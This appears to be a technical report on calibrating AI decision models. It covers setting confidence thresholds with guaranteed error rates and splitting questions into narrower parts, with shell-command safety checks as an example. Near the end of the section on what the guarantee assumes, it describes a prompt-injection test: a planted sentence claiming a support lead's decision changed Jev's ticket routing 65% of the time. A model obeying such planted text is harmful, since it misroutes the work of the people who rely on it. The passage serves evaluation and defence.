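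Even a fresh answer from the teacher matched the reference built from its other answers only 73.5% of the time. Jev, Gemma and Qwen3.6-27B all scored within a percentage point of that figure. A model can score higher by learning the teacher's most common answer, which makes it more consistent than any single attempt by the teacher. The fine-tuned DeBERTa probably reached 0.793 this way. Its lead over Jev on typed-decisions shows that it learned to answer like the teacher, which is useful only if the teacher answers well. The leads on CLINC-150, Banking77 and GoEmotions are better evidence for training on labels, because those benchmarks' answers don't come from a model.

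The tests of option names are less affected by this problem because the share of changed answers doesn't depend on which answer is right. Calibration does depend on it, so Jev's ECE of 0.033 on typed-decisions means that its confidence closely predicts how often it agrees with a small language model. A company that wants to pay invoices automatically needs to know how often Jev is right about them, so its own staff would have to label a sample.

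## Equal accuracy, unequal coverage: setting a threshold with a known error rate

Rafe and Das measured nearly equal accuracy on typed-decisions for Jev (0.732) and Qwen3.6-27B (0.733), using the likelihood of each option as Qwen's probability. Jev is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.033 compared with Qwen's 0.061. But at 5% risk, meaning that one in twenty accepted answers is wrong, Jev's coverage is only 13% and Qwen's is 42%. A company that tolerates this error rate would have to review the remaining 87% of decisions with Jev and 58% with Qwen.

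Each model gets about 535 of the 2,000 decisions wrong, but Qwen's confidence separates wrong decisions from correct ones better. About 840 of Qwen's decisions are accepted, and 42% of those sent to review are wrong. About 260 of Jev's are accepted, and 30% of those sent to review are wrong. Jev's confidence separates them less well even though its ECE is lower, as with model A in the opening example.

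Chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval for coverage is 10% to 24% for Jev and 36% to 47% for Qwen.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Jev's probabilities have only two decimals. Every answer with a probability of 0.995 or more comes back as 1.00, and a program has to accept or escalate all of these together. When Rafe and Das rounded Qwen's probabilities in the same way, its coverage stayed at 42%, so two decimals are enough for a ranking as good as Qwen's. This check doesn't measure how much coverage Jev loses to rounding, because Jev's original probabilities might be more tightly bunched near 1.

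Errors in the labels, which a small language model wrote, are another possible cause of the gap. If 13 of Jev's 260 accepted decisions were right but counted as errors because the label was wrong, they would use up the whole error allowance. But Qwen is scored against the same labels, so bad labels explain the gap only if Qwen's confidence predicts the small model's answers better than Jev's does. That could happen if Qwen and the small model learned from similar material. Having people label a sample of the questions would help settle this.

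Typed-decisions also mixes yes-or-no questions with questions that have up to five options, and a single threshold covers them all. Suppose that at a confidence of 0.95, a model answers 99% of yes-or-no questions correctly and 91% of questions on a five-level scale. With equal numbers of each, the average accuracy is 95%, so the calibration looks perfect. But a threshold of 0.95 accepts answers from both groups despite the difference in accuracy. Separate thresholds for each type of question could raise coverage without changing the model.

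### From 93% coverage to none

Jev's coverage at 5% risk is 93% on CLINC-150, the set of requests to a virtual assistant, but only 13% on typed-decisions. Its ECE is nearly the same on both, at 0.032 on CLINC-150.

Much of this difference comes from accuracy. Jev gets about 52 of the 600 CLINC-150 requests wrong, so it needs to remove only about half of its errors to reach a 5% error rate. It does this by escalating about 42 requests, including about 25 that it got wrong. On typed-decisions, its initial error rate is 27%, so it has to remove most of its errors.

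On the four social-science tasks combined, Jev's coverage at 5% risk is zero. No model exceeds 17% coverage on any of these tasks, except the two that had trained on the emotion collection. Even in the most confident tenth of each decision model's answers across the four tasks, at least a fifth are wrong. Temperature scaling greatly improved Jev's calibration on these tasks, but it can do little to increase coverage.

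Even on typed-decisions, Jev's stated confidence isn't precise enough to set the threshold by itself, because an ECE of 0.033 is large when the permitted error rate is only 5%. The user also needs labelled examples, and how they use them affects how far they can trust the result.

### Choosing the threshold on separate data

Rafe and Das chose the thresholds for all the coverage figures so far after seeing which test answers were right, so the results look better than a new user should expect. Suppose a model's 200 most confident answers come from a group with a true error rate of 6%. On average, 12 would be wrong, but there is about a one-in-three chance that 10 or fewer would be, which would appear to meet the 5% target. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the most coverage makes such a result more likely.

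The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled examples and measure coverage and risk on another. For typed-decisions, Rafe and Das chose the threshold on 1,500 decisions from the training portion. For CLINC-150, they divided the requests into five groups, chose a threshold on four and applied it to the fifth, then repeated this for each group.

| Benchmark and model | Coverage, threshold chosen on test answers | Coverage, threshold chosen on separate data | Error rate among accepted | 95% upper bound |
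|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed-decisions, Jev | 13% | 17% | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| Typed-decisions, Qwen3.6-27B (likelihood) | 42% | 41% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| Typed-decisions, Nimble-9B | 20% | 16% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Typed-decisions, Kev-9B | 12% | 2% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Typed-decisions, Gemma-4-31B (likelihood) | 28% | 38% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Typed-decisions, Gemma-4-31B (stated) | 12% | 12% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| CLINC-150, Jev | 93% | 93% | 4.9% | 6.6% |
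| CLINC-150, Qwen3.6-27B (likelihood) | 86% | 85% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| CLINC-150, Kev-9B | 61% | 61% | 4.9% | 7.2% |

Qwen keeps its large advantage on typed-decisions. Jev's coverage there rose from 13% to 17%, but its error rate was above the target. The pattern was stronger for Gemma's likelihoods, which gained ten points of coverage with an error rate of 7.2%. Kev-9B instead lost most of its coverage. Coverage at a threshold chosen in advance should therefore be reported with the error rate, because the model may have gained coverage by exceeding the target error rate.

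Testing the threshold on separate data removes the bias that comes from choosing and testing it on the same answers, but it adds no safety margin. The rule picks the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate at or below 5% on the first set, so the rate on new cases can easily exceed 5%. The last column of the table shows how far above 5% the true rate could plausibly be.

### An upper bound on the error rate

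Suppose a program accepts $n$ labelled answers at a threshold chosen beforehand, and $k$ of them are wrong. The upper bound $U$ is the true error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}U^{j}(1-U)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. It is exact in that it uses the binomial distribution instead of an approximation. If the true error rate were higher than $U$, a result this good would be even less likely, so the user can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most $U$.

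With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-U)^n=0.05$. A claim of at most 5% errors then needs 59 accepted answers, the smallest $n$ for which $0.95^n$ is no more than 0.05. A claim of at most 1% needs 299. A model with 13% coverage needs about 450 labelled questions to yield 59 accepted answers.

On typed-decisions, Kev-9B accepted about 44 decisions and got all of them right, but because the sample is so small, the upper bound on its error rate is still 6.6%. On CLINC-150, Jev accepted about 558 requests and got roughly 27 wrong, an error rate just under 5%. To support the 5% claim with that many answers, it could have made at most 19 errors, or 3.4%. The observed rate must always be below the target, by a larger margin when the sample is smaller.

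The formula also gives the limit of roughly 0.7% mentioned earlier for the engineer's InjecAgent test, which Tech Trenches reports. At a threshold of 0.90, Jev made no errors in about 454 accepted answers, and solving $(1-U)^{454}=0.05$ gives $U$ as 0.66%. This supports a limit of 1% but not 0.5%, which would need 598 accepted answers without an error. At an error rate of 0.66%, a service that accepted 10,000 such answers a day would accept 66 wrong ones.

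This bound assumes that the engineer chose 0.90 before seeing the results. If the engineer had compared ten thresholds and reported the best, correcting for the number tried would make the bound about 1.2%.

### Learn-then-Test

A user normally wants to try many thresholds, because the right one is unknown. If 50 bad thresholds each had a 5% chance of passing, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 92%. In practice the tests are not fully independent, because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same answers, but the risk of passing a bad threshold still grows with the number tried.

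Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a series of statistical tests. Applied to acceptance thresholds, their procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data, which are the labelled examples set aside for this purpose.
2. For each candidate, start from the assumption that its true error rate is above the limit, and calculate how likely so few errors would then be.
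3. Keep only the candidates for which this probability is very small. With the Bonferroni correction, "very small" means the total permitted chance of a mistake divided by the number of candidates.
4. Choose any of the remaining candidates, usually the one with the highest coverage.

The user can choose freely in the last step because the correction covers all the candidates together. Rafe and Das tested 50 thresholds against a limit of 5% errors, with an overall confidence of 90%. Each threshold therefore had to pass at a level of 0.10/50 = 0.002. With no errors, this takes 122 accepted answers instead of 59, because $0.95^{122}$ is the first power to fall below 0.002. Each error raises the requirement further:

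| Errors among accepted calibration answers | Accepted answers needed, one threshold at 95% confidence | Accepted answers needed, 50 thresholds at 90% overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 122 |
| 1 | 93 | 166 |
| 2 | 124 | 204 |
| 5 | 208 | 305 |

Rafe and Das then applied these thresholds to the test questions. The table shows coverage, with the number of errors among accepted answers in brackets.

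| Model | Typed-decisions | CLINC-150 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 8.3% (4 of 166) | 52.8% (3 of 317) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (likelihood) | 16.3% (2 of 326) | 25.3% (6 of 152) |
| Nimble-9B | 8.9% (4 of 179) | none |
| Gemma-4-31B (stated) | none | 50.7% (5 of 304) |
| decider-2b | none | 18.0% (3 of 108) |
| Kev-9B | none | none |
| Gemma-4-31B (likelihood) | none | none |

With the guarantee, Jev's coverage on CLINC-150 falls from 93% to 52.8%, so a person would review 283 of the 600 requests instead of about 42. The error rate among the accepted requests falls to 0.9%, far below the 5% limit, because with so few examples only a much stricter threshold can guarantee that the rate is below 5%.

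Much of the lost coverage is due to the small calibration set. With about 480 requests for calibration, 93% coverage leaves about 446 accepted answers. Learn-then-Test would allow only nine errors among them, or 2%, but Jev's error rate at that coverage is close to 5%. With 5,000 accepted answers, the procedure would allow an error rate of about 4.1%, so more labels would recover some of the lost coverage without any improvement in the model.

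Kev-9B lacks coverage on typed-decisions for a similar reason. It reached 12% coverage when Rafe and Das chose the threshold on the test answers, and the same coverage would mean accepting about 180 of the 1,500 calibration decisions. At an error rate of 5%, nine of those would be wrong, but the statistical test allows only one error.

Gemma's likelihoods fail for a different reason. They give the selected option a probability of at least 0.999 in 96% of the CLINC-150 decisions, so even a very strict candidate threshold accepts nearly all of them. Rafe and Das conclude that such a model needs recalibration before it can get any guaranteed coverage. A higher temperature would spread out the probabilities so that the fixed candidate thresholds could separate them, even if the ranking stayed the same.

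Choosing a threshold on separate data is another way to get a guarantee. For Gemma's stated probabilities on typed-decisions, Learn-then-Test gave no coverage, but the threshold chosen on separate data accepted 12% of the test decisions, with an upper bound of 3.6% on the error rate. That bound needs no correction for trying many thresholds, because Rafe and Das tested only one on the new data. However, a user whose single threshold fails can't simply try another on the same examples. Picking out Gemma because its bound happened to be low also brings back the problem of multiple attempts, but across models instead of thresholds.

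### Earlier and later methods

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced guaranteed thresholds for modern neural networks. The method sorts the labelled examples by confidence and searches for the loosest threshold that passes the exact binomial test. It starts in the middle, then tries a looser threshold if the test passes or a stricter one if it fails, halving the range each time. With 5,000 examples, this takes 13 tests, and the method divides the permitted chance that the guarantee fails among them.

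The method uses confidence only to rank the answers, so the guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled photographs from CIFAR-10 to set a limit of 1% errors at 99.9% confidence. Their classifier accepted 78.6% of a separate test set, with errors on 0.92% of the accepted photographs. Its overall accuracy was 93.5%, only slightly better than Jev's on CLINC-150, yet it met a much stricter limit with more coverage. It had a different task and about ten times as many calibration examples, so we can infer little about Jev from this result, but it shows that a guarantee doesn't always require giving up half the coverage.

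Each threshold in the search depends on earlier results from the same data, so a different sample would have led to different thresholds. This makes it less clear that correcting for 13 tests is enough. Learn-then-Test avoids this problem by fixing the candidate thresholds in advance.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe an alternative to the Bonferroni correction called fixed-sequence testing. The user orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, typically from strict to loose, then tests each in turn at the full permitted level and stops at the first failure. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and at 90% confidence the chance of that is at most 10%. Because the permitted level is not divided by 50, 45 accepted answers without an error are enough to pass, compared with 122 under the Bonferroni correction. In the Kev-9B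 example, a threshold with 180 accepted answers could pass with up to four errors instead of at most one. Some of the empty entries in the table may therefore be due to the Bonferroni correction.

However, a very strict starting threshold may accept only 20 calibration answers, which is too few to pass even if all are correct. The procedure would then stop before reaching a useful threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points, as long as the user divides the permitted chance of a mistake among them. With five starting points and 90% overall confidence, a threshold that accepts no wrong answers must accept at least 77 answers to pass.

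Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, apply a similar idea to language models that write their answers. Their method gives each answer an uncertainty score and accepts those that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, it starts strict and loosens in steps, computes the Clopper–Pearson bound at each step, and keeps the last threshold before the bound reaches the limit. Wang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of text questions and one set of questions about images, and report that it kept to the chosen error rates and accepted more correct answers than an earlier method, conformal alignment.

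The COIN paper argues that its method needs no Bonferroni correction because the error rate typically rises as the threshold loosens. The error rate doesn't always rise, since a model can be wrong most often when it is most confident. Fixed-sequence testing gives a better justification because it holds even if the error rate goes up and down, but only if the procedure stops at the first failure. A user who looks past a failed threshold and picks a looser one that passes still needs a correction. COIN also has difficulty at the strict end, where it accepts too few answers to bring the bound on the error rate below the limit.

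### What the guarantee assumes

All these methods assume that the calibration examples are independent and come from the same population as the cases the program will handle later. Typed-decisions doesn't quite satisfy the first condition because it has five questions about each invoice, incident or conversation, and a model that misinterprets the text may get several of them wrong. Rafe and Das account for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole texts, but the binomial test treats each decision as independent. In the worst case, 166 accepted decisions could come from only 34 texts, fewer than the 59 independent cases needed for even the simplest 5% claim. The guarantee is more convincing on CLINC-150, where each request has one question. A user can avoid the problem by calibrating with one randomly chosen question per text.

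The limit also applies to an average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial that includes Learn-then-Test, defines risk as the loss averaged over the distribution of test cases. Suppose a company accepts 900 customer-service answers with 18 errors and 100 invoice answers with 22. The overall error rate is 4%, within the limit, although 22% of the accepted invoice answers are wrong. If the company wants to limit invoice errors separately, it needs a separate threshold for invoices and enough labelled invoices to test it.

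The 90% confidence refers to the choice of calibration examples. If many companies followed the procedure with different samples, up to one in ten could end up with a threshold whose true error rate was above 5%. Even with a true error rate of 5%, 100 accepted answers will sometimes include eight or nine errors.

A change in the incoming cases can break the guarantee. Tech Trenches describes an evaluation in which Jev's calibration looked reasonable for routing support tickets but failed on random 3-SAT, a type of logic problem in which some formulas have a solution and others don't. Jev classified every formula as solvable, and its average probability changed by only 0.026 as the share that were solvable went from none to all. No threshold set on the ticket data would have helped. Requests in a new language or outside the listed categories can cause the same kind of failure, though it is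 usually less extreme.

Hostile users are a particular problem because they don't send random cases. In the same evaluation, adding a sentence claiming that a support lead had already decided where a ticket should go changed Jev's routing 65% of the time. Its confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.62, so a threshold of 0.9 might have caught many of these tickets. But an attacker can keep changing the wording until the model gives a confident wrong answer. InjecAgent's fixed set of attacks can't establish an error rate against such an attacker.

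Changing the system, for example by adding an option or moving to a new model version, can also invalidate the guarantee. Rafe and Das requested Jev 1.13.0 by its exact version number because the name "jev-latest" can switch to a different version without notice. A company should also request an exact version, and repeat the calibration whenever it changes the version, the wording or the options.

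A gradual change in the cases is harder to notice because people normally check only the answers that the program escalates. Those are the doubtful cases, so their error rate doesn't show how well the threshold works. The company also has to check a random sample of the accepted answers. If it finds no errors in a sample of 59, it again has 95% confidence that the current error rate is at most 5%.

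## Splitting one question into several: how the parts determine the result

A limit on the error rate of one question does not carry over to a decision that combines several. Such decisions are common because TypeSafe advises its customers to replace a broad question with narrow ones, a method called question decomposition. For example, to check whether a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system) is dangerous, a program could ask five yes-or-no questions about whether the command deletes files, sends data to another computer, changes access permissions, runs downloaded code or turns off logging. Ordinary code then combines the answers by a fixed rule, such as blocking the command if any answer is yes.

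These five checks are parallel. None depends on another's answer, so the program can send them all in one request. In a sequence, one answer determines the next question. For example, a virtual assistant might first ask which domain a user's message belongs to and, if the answer is travel, offer only travel intents in the next question. This takes two requests because a decision model answers the questions in one request independently.

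Researchers were splitting questions into parts before decision models existed. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) trained a model to split hard questions into simpler ones. For example, a system can find which profession H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus shared by asking about each man separately. One model answered the simpler questions, and another used those answers to answer the original. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs, this raised the F1 score, here a measure of shared words, from 77.0 to 80.1. On two harder versions, the gains were 10 and 11 points. Because the final model also saw the original question and text, it could override a bad partial answer, which a fixed rule for combining answers cannot do.

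### The combination rule

Suppose that each of the five checks flags 3% of harmless commands and 70% of harmful ones, and that their errors are independent. If $f$ is the chance that one check flags a command, the chance that at least $k$ of $n$ checks flag it is

$$P(\text{at least }k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}f^{j}(1-f)^{n-j}.$$

If one flag is enough to block a command, the program blocks 1 − 0.97⁵ = 14.1% of harmless commands and 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% of harmful ones. If the program requires at least two flags, the figures fall to 0.85% and 96.9%. The last two columns of the table show the results of each rule for 10,000 commands, of which 100 are harmful.

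| Flags needed to block | Harmless blocked | Harmful blocked | Harmless commands blocked, of 9,900 | Harmful commands missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1% | 99.8% | 1,399 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.85% | 96.9% | 84 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 83.7% | 3 | 16 |
| 5 | almost none | 16.8% | 0 | 83 |

The model's answers are the same in every row, so no single check becomes more accurate. Requiring a second flag lets through about 1,315 more harmless commands and three more harmful ones.

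Programs can also average the probabilities, but this may hide a serious problem. If the model gives a probability of 0.98 that a command deletes files and 0.02 for each of the other four dangers, the average is 0.21, and a threshold of 0.5 allows the command. A rule that uses the highest probability blocks it. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports a similar failure when a language model scored candidate answers on several criteria. Splitting the evaluation did not help when the program added the scores back together, but it did when the program used them to sort the candidates into groups. Compared with a majority vote, one judge's scores lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points under one rule and raised it by 6.7 points under another, which let the judge overrule the vote only if the evidence met a separate test. The experiment is small. The paper's record of overrides covers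 30 decisions, and a gain of 6.7 points on 30 decisions is two more correct answers.

### Correlated errors

Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because the same model reads the same command five times, and a misleading comment in the command could cause several wrong answers at once. Even when an answer does not depend on the other questions in the request, as Feng (2026) found for 19 of 21 open models in *JevBench*, a model can still misread the same text in every answer.

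Suppose all five checks return the same answer on some share of commands and are independent on the rest. Each check still flags 3% of harmless commands and 70% of harmful ones. The correlation between any two checks equals that share.

| Correlation | One flag: harmless blocked | One flag: harmful blocked | Two flags: harmless blocked | Two flags: harmful blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1% | 99.8% | 0.85% | 96.9% |
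| 0.2 | 11.9% | 93.8% | 1.3% | 91.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.6% | 84.9% | 1.9% | 83.5% |
| 1 | 3% | 70% | 3% | 70% |

Correlation lets more harmful commands through under both rules. It reduces false alarms if one flag is enough, because the mistaken flags fall on fewer commands, but increases them if two are needed. At a correlation of 1, the five checks perform no better than one.

Some correlation is likely in practice. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) asked a model both the full HotpotQA questions and their parts. The model got 85.1% of the parts right when its full answer was right, but only 64.4% when its full answer was wrong. Texts that are hard for the broad question therefore tend to be hard for the narrow ones too. This also makes the partial answers useful as a warning that the full answer may be wrong.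 People who saw them correctly judged whether the full answer was right in 63.5% of cases, compared with 58.2% for people who saw only the full question and answer.

Removing checks that nearly duplicate each other eliminates one source of correlation. *Prosa* (Malaquias et al., 2026) describes a method that splits coarse grading criteria into finer ones and then deletes those that overlap. Requiring several flags makes sense if the checks detect signs of the same problem, but not if each covers a different danger. Suppose each harmful command poses only one of the five dangers, so the check for that danger flags it 70% of the time and the other four each flag it 3% of the time. Blocking on one flag then catches 73% of harmful commands, while requiring two catches only 8%.

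### Confidence in the combined answer

Combining calibrated probabilities for the parts of a question does not guarantee a calibrated probability for the whole. Suppose a company pays an invoice only if the goods have arrived and a manager has approved it, and a calibrated model gives each condition a probability of 0.9. Among 100 such invoices, about ten lack the goods and about ten lack the approval. The company should pay about 90 invoices if these are the same ten, but only about 80 if none of them overlap. The model is calibrated on each condition in both cases, because that calibration doesn't depend on how many invoices fail both conditions.

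For $n$ conditions with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the probability that all of them hold lies within limits that go back to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i-(n-1)\Bigr)\ \le\ P(\text{all hold})\ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

If two conditions each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both hold is between 0.8 and 0.9. With five such conditions, the probability that all hold is between 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.59, which is correct if the conditions are independent. If they aren't, a program that multiplies might escalate invoices even though 90% of them meet all the conditions. A program that uses the lowest probability might pay invoices with a confidence of 0.9 when only half of them meet all the conditions.

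The company therefore has to measure confidence in the combined answer on labelled commands that have all five answers. If the checks are independent, about 84 harmful and 3 harmless commands out of the 10,000 get three or more flags, so a command with that many flags is harmful 97% of the time. If the checks have a correlation of 0.5, the counts are 77 harmful and 150 harmless, and the figure falls to 34%. Testing each check separately would not show this difference, because each check flags 3% of harmless commands and 70% of harmful ones in both situations.

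With such labels, the number of flags can serve as a confidence score. If the checks are independent, the program could allow commands with no flag or one, block those with three or more, and send the roughly 95 commands with two to a person. The methods for guaranteeing a threshold then apply to the combined result. The figures also depend on how common harmful commands are, so the company has to measure them again if that changes.

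The wording of narrow questions can also change their probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Jev 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. When they asked separately whether each label applied, the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Deußer and colleagues found a larger excess of this kind when asking about many labels at once. Jev's Noul probability for a label also differed from its Choice probability by 0.09 on average. In 32 of 480 pairs, the probabilities for a statement and its negation fell on the same side of 0.5, so a program using that boundary would accept both or reject both. The result can therefore depend on whether a rule uses "is this safe?" or "is this unsafe?".

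Asking the model directly whether all conditions hold can still produce inconsistent probabilities. One of Feng's tests checks that "A and B" never gets a higher probability than A or B alone. In an example from the paper, A gets 0.60, B gets 0.70 and both together get 0.66, which breaks the rule because 0.66 is higher than 0.60. Across 50 such rules, the 21 open models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100. A reference model that gives every option the same probability, whatever the text, scored 89.4, so a high consistency score doesn't show that a model is useful.

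### Domain first, then intent

In a sequence, a mistake at the first step usually can't be repaired. If an assistant chooses the wrong domain, the correct intent is missing from the next list. Rafe and Das express this as an identity. Let $D_i$ be 1 if the model picks the right domain for request $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $I_i$ be 1 if it picks the right intent from the right domain's list. Then

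$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\,I_i.$$

The identity holds only if every intent belongs to exactly one domain and the model always answers the same request the same way. Rafe and Das used it to calculate the result without asking the model to choose an intent from the wrong domain, where every answer would be wrong. Jev's answers vary slightly between runs, so its result is an estimate.

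They applied it to the 600 CLINC-150 requests, whose 150 intents fall into 10 domains of 15 each.

| Model | One question, 150 options | Domain, then intent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.913 | 0.673 |
| Kev-9B | 0.850 | 0.602 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.860 | 0.593 |
| this-that-model-1.0 | 0.863 | 0.523 |
| decider-2b | 0.860 | 0.518 |
| Kev-0.8B | 0.685 | 0.382 |
| Laya (English) | refused | 0.365 |
| Laya (multilingual) | 0.005 | 0.302 |

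Jev chose the right domain for 70.3% of the requests, or about 422, and then the right intent for about 404 of these. The first step therefore caused about 178 of its 196 errors, and even a perfect second step could not have raised the accuracy above 70.3%. Choosing among ten domains proved harder than choosing among 150 intents, probably because a broad domain describes a request less precisely than an intent does. If a list contains both "banking" and "credit cards", a question about a card payment could fit either, while the intent "pay a bill" is clear.

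Only the two Laya models gained from the split, because the full list of options exceeded their input limits. So Rafe and Das recommend splitting only when the options don't fit within a model's input limit.

A program could reduce the damage by keeping several domains open. It would ask the model for the best intent within each likely domain, multiply that intent's probability by the domain's, and choose the intent with the highest product. Suppose the model gives banking 0.55 and credit cards 0.45, and the best intents within them get 0.40 and 0.95. The strict sequence picks the banking intent, but the credit card intent has the higher product (0.43 against 0.22). Rafe and Das did not test this version, which needs more questions and reasonably accurate domain probabilities.

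### When splitting helps

Splitting a question can help a model by giving it less text to consider. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which introduced the model of that name, tested systems on questions about a map. Every system that could do the task at all was nearly perfect when it received only the relevant part of the map, and less accurate when it received the whole map. Perez and colleagues found something similar on HotpotQA. Their final model did as well when it received only the sentences containing the partial answers (80.2) as when it also received the simpler questions (80.1), so most of the gain came from finding the right text.

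A Jev request does not provide this benefit automatically, because all its questions share one state. The program also has to select the relevant passage for each question, and if it selects the wrong one, the model answers without the evidence.

Splitting can also replace a vague criterion with specific ones. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), language models graded answers to open biomedical questions. Replacing scores on a few abstract qualities with a fixed checklist for each question raised the rank correlation between the graders from 0.35 to 0.82. Nobody had yet compared their grades with those of human experts, so the graders may still agree on wrong grades. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) split the correctness of a programming agent's work into meeting the specification, producing the right output and avoiding errors. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and averaging the three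 scores gave 78.3%. These results don't show whether the three criteria together are better than one broad question.

Writing the criteria down may matter more than asking about them separately. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) had three Anthropic models judge reports, some of them flawed. Without stated criteria, all three models passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of the reports with a missing finding. Six handwritten yes-or-no checks caught every flawed report and passed 95.8% of the correct ones. Putting the same checks into one paragraph and asking for a single verdict worked just as well, passing 97.9%. Twelve checks written by a model also caught every flaw but passed only 4.2% of the correct reports in both formats, so the difference came from the content of the checks.

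These judges were general language models. A decision model may gain more from separate questions, because Jev loses accuracy when one question takes several steps of inference. A fair test must still include a single question with equally detailed criteria, which *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) recommends as a strong baseline that takes little compute.

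### When splitting harms

A set of narrow questions can leave something out. None of the five checks on shell commands covers whether a command will fill the disk, so "no" can be the right answer to all five even though the command is dangerous. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges* describes the same problem in grading. If a grader splits a student's answer into statements and checks each one, it can find false statements but not missing ones. Splitting the reference answer instead produces a list of required points, which works well for judging completeness but less well for judging whether the student's statements are true.

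Narrow questions can also lose the context that gives them meaning. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev graded answers to chemistry questions, one criterion at a time. Putting each criterion inside a fixed question wording raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points over sending the criterion alone. The largest gain, 43.2 points, came on a nine-word criterion about additional energy becoming kinetic energy, which is hard to interpret by itself. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the same wording raised average accuracy by only 1.0 point. It improved five criteria and worsened nine, though each of these changes was measured on at most 25 cases. Developers therefore need to test the wording of each narrow question.

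Some parts of a question are no easier to answer than the whole. The map model in *this-that-model-1.0* could identify which range the length of a shortest route fell into, but it was right about whether that length was odd or even only 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. Its success with ranges doesn't help a program that needs to know whether the length is odd or even.

Finally, the extra steps can turn right answers into wrong ones. Khan, BG and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, studied models that answer questions about images. The model wrote a simpler question, answered it and then reconsidered its original answer. Khan and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers this corrected, $C$, and the share of right answers it spoiled, $S$. If the original error rate is $e$, accuracy changes by

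$$\Delta=e\,C-(1-e)\,S.$$

On one set of questions, a model with an error rate of 50.3% corrected 7.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 10.9% of its right ones, which lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. Improving accuracy is harder when the model is already more accurate. At an error rate of 10%, accuracy rises only if the share of wrong answers corrected is more than nine times the share of right answers spoiled.

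Errors in the partial answers cause much of the damage. On another dataset, simpler questions and partial answers written by people raised a larger model's accuracy from 79.1% to 89.8%. When the model answered those questions itself, it reached only 83.9%.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a similar trade-off when language models judged claims against mixed evidence. Listing the evidence for and against each claim before judging it corrected 42% to 55% of the verdicts that had wrongly taken one side. But in one sample it removed 17 of these errors and added 11 of another kind, in which the model wrongly called the evidence conflicting. The models became more likely to choose "conflicting" in general, without getting better at recognising when it was correct.

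Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by splitting only questions on which the model's confidence was low. The model that had lost 1.5 points gained 1.2 when they split only the 33% of questions it was least confident about. They chose the threshold that worked best on those same questions, so the gain on new questions would probably be somewhat smaller. Some of the gain may also come from asking again. Many of the simpler questions that small models wrote were gibberish, yet they raised accuracy by up to 22 points on a caption-matching test where the original model had scored below chance. An evaluation therefore needs to compare splitting with a second attempt at the undivided question to show how much the split itself contributes.

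## Shell commands and radiology reports: what splitting questions did to measured accuracy

Two published results suggest that splitting questions helps Jev a great deal. Both come from an evaluation, summarised by Tech Trenches, in which one engineer tested Jev on ten public datasets. The same evaluation produced the error-free InjecAgent result at a threshold of 0.90. Its roughly 22,500 calls cost an estimated $2.19, or about a hundredth of a cent each.

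In the first test, a program had to block the dangerous commands in a hand-built set of 130 shell commands and let the rest run. After the engineer replaced one broad question with several narrow ones and combined the answers in code, the false positive rate (the share of harmless commands blocked) fell from 14.5% to 1.8%.

The second comes from SkillRetBench, which tests whether a system can find the skills (packaged instructions) that an AI agent needs for a task. On tasks that combine several skills, restructuring the questions raised Recall@1 from 9% to 81%.

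### How much 130 commands can show

Tech Trenches gives the false positive rates without the counts. If both versions judged the same harmless commands, only two group sizes up to 130 give rates that round to 14.5% and 1.8%. The table shows both sizes, with exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Harmless commands | Blocked, one question | 95% interval | Blocked, split questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
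| 55 | 8 | 6.5% to 26.7% | 1 | 0.05% to 9.7% |
| 110 | 16 | 8.5% to 22.5% | 2 | 0.2% to 6.4% |

The fall in the false positive rate is probably not due to chance. Across the 55 harmless commands, splitting the question removed at least seven false positives and added at most one. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided change less than once in 25 times. But the false positive rate on new commands could still be several times the reported 1.8%.

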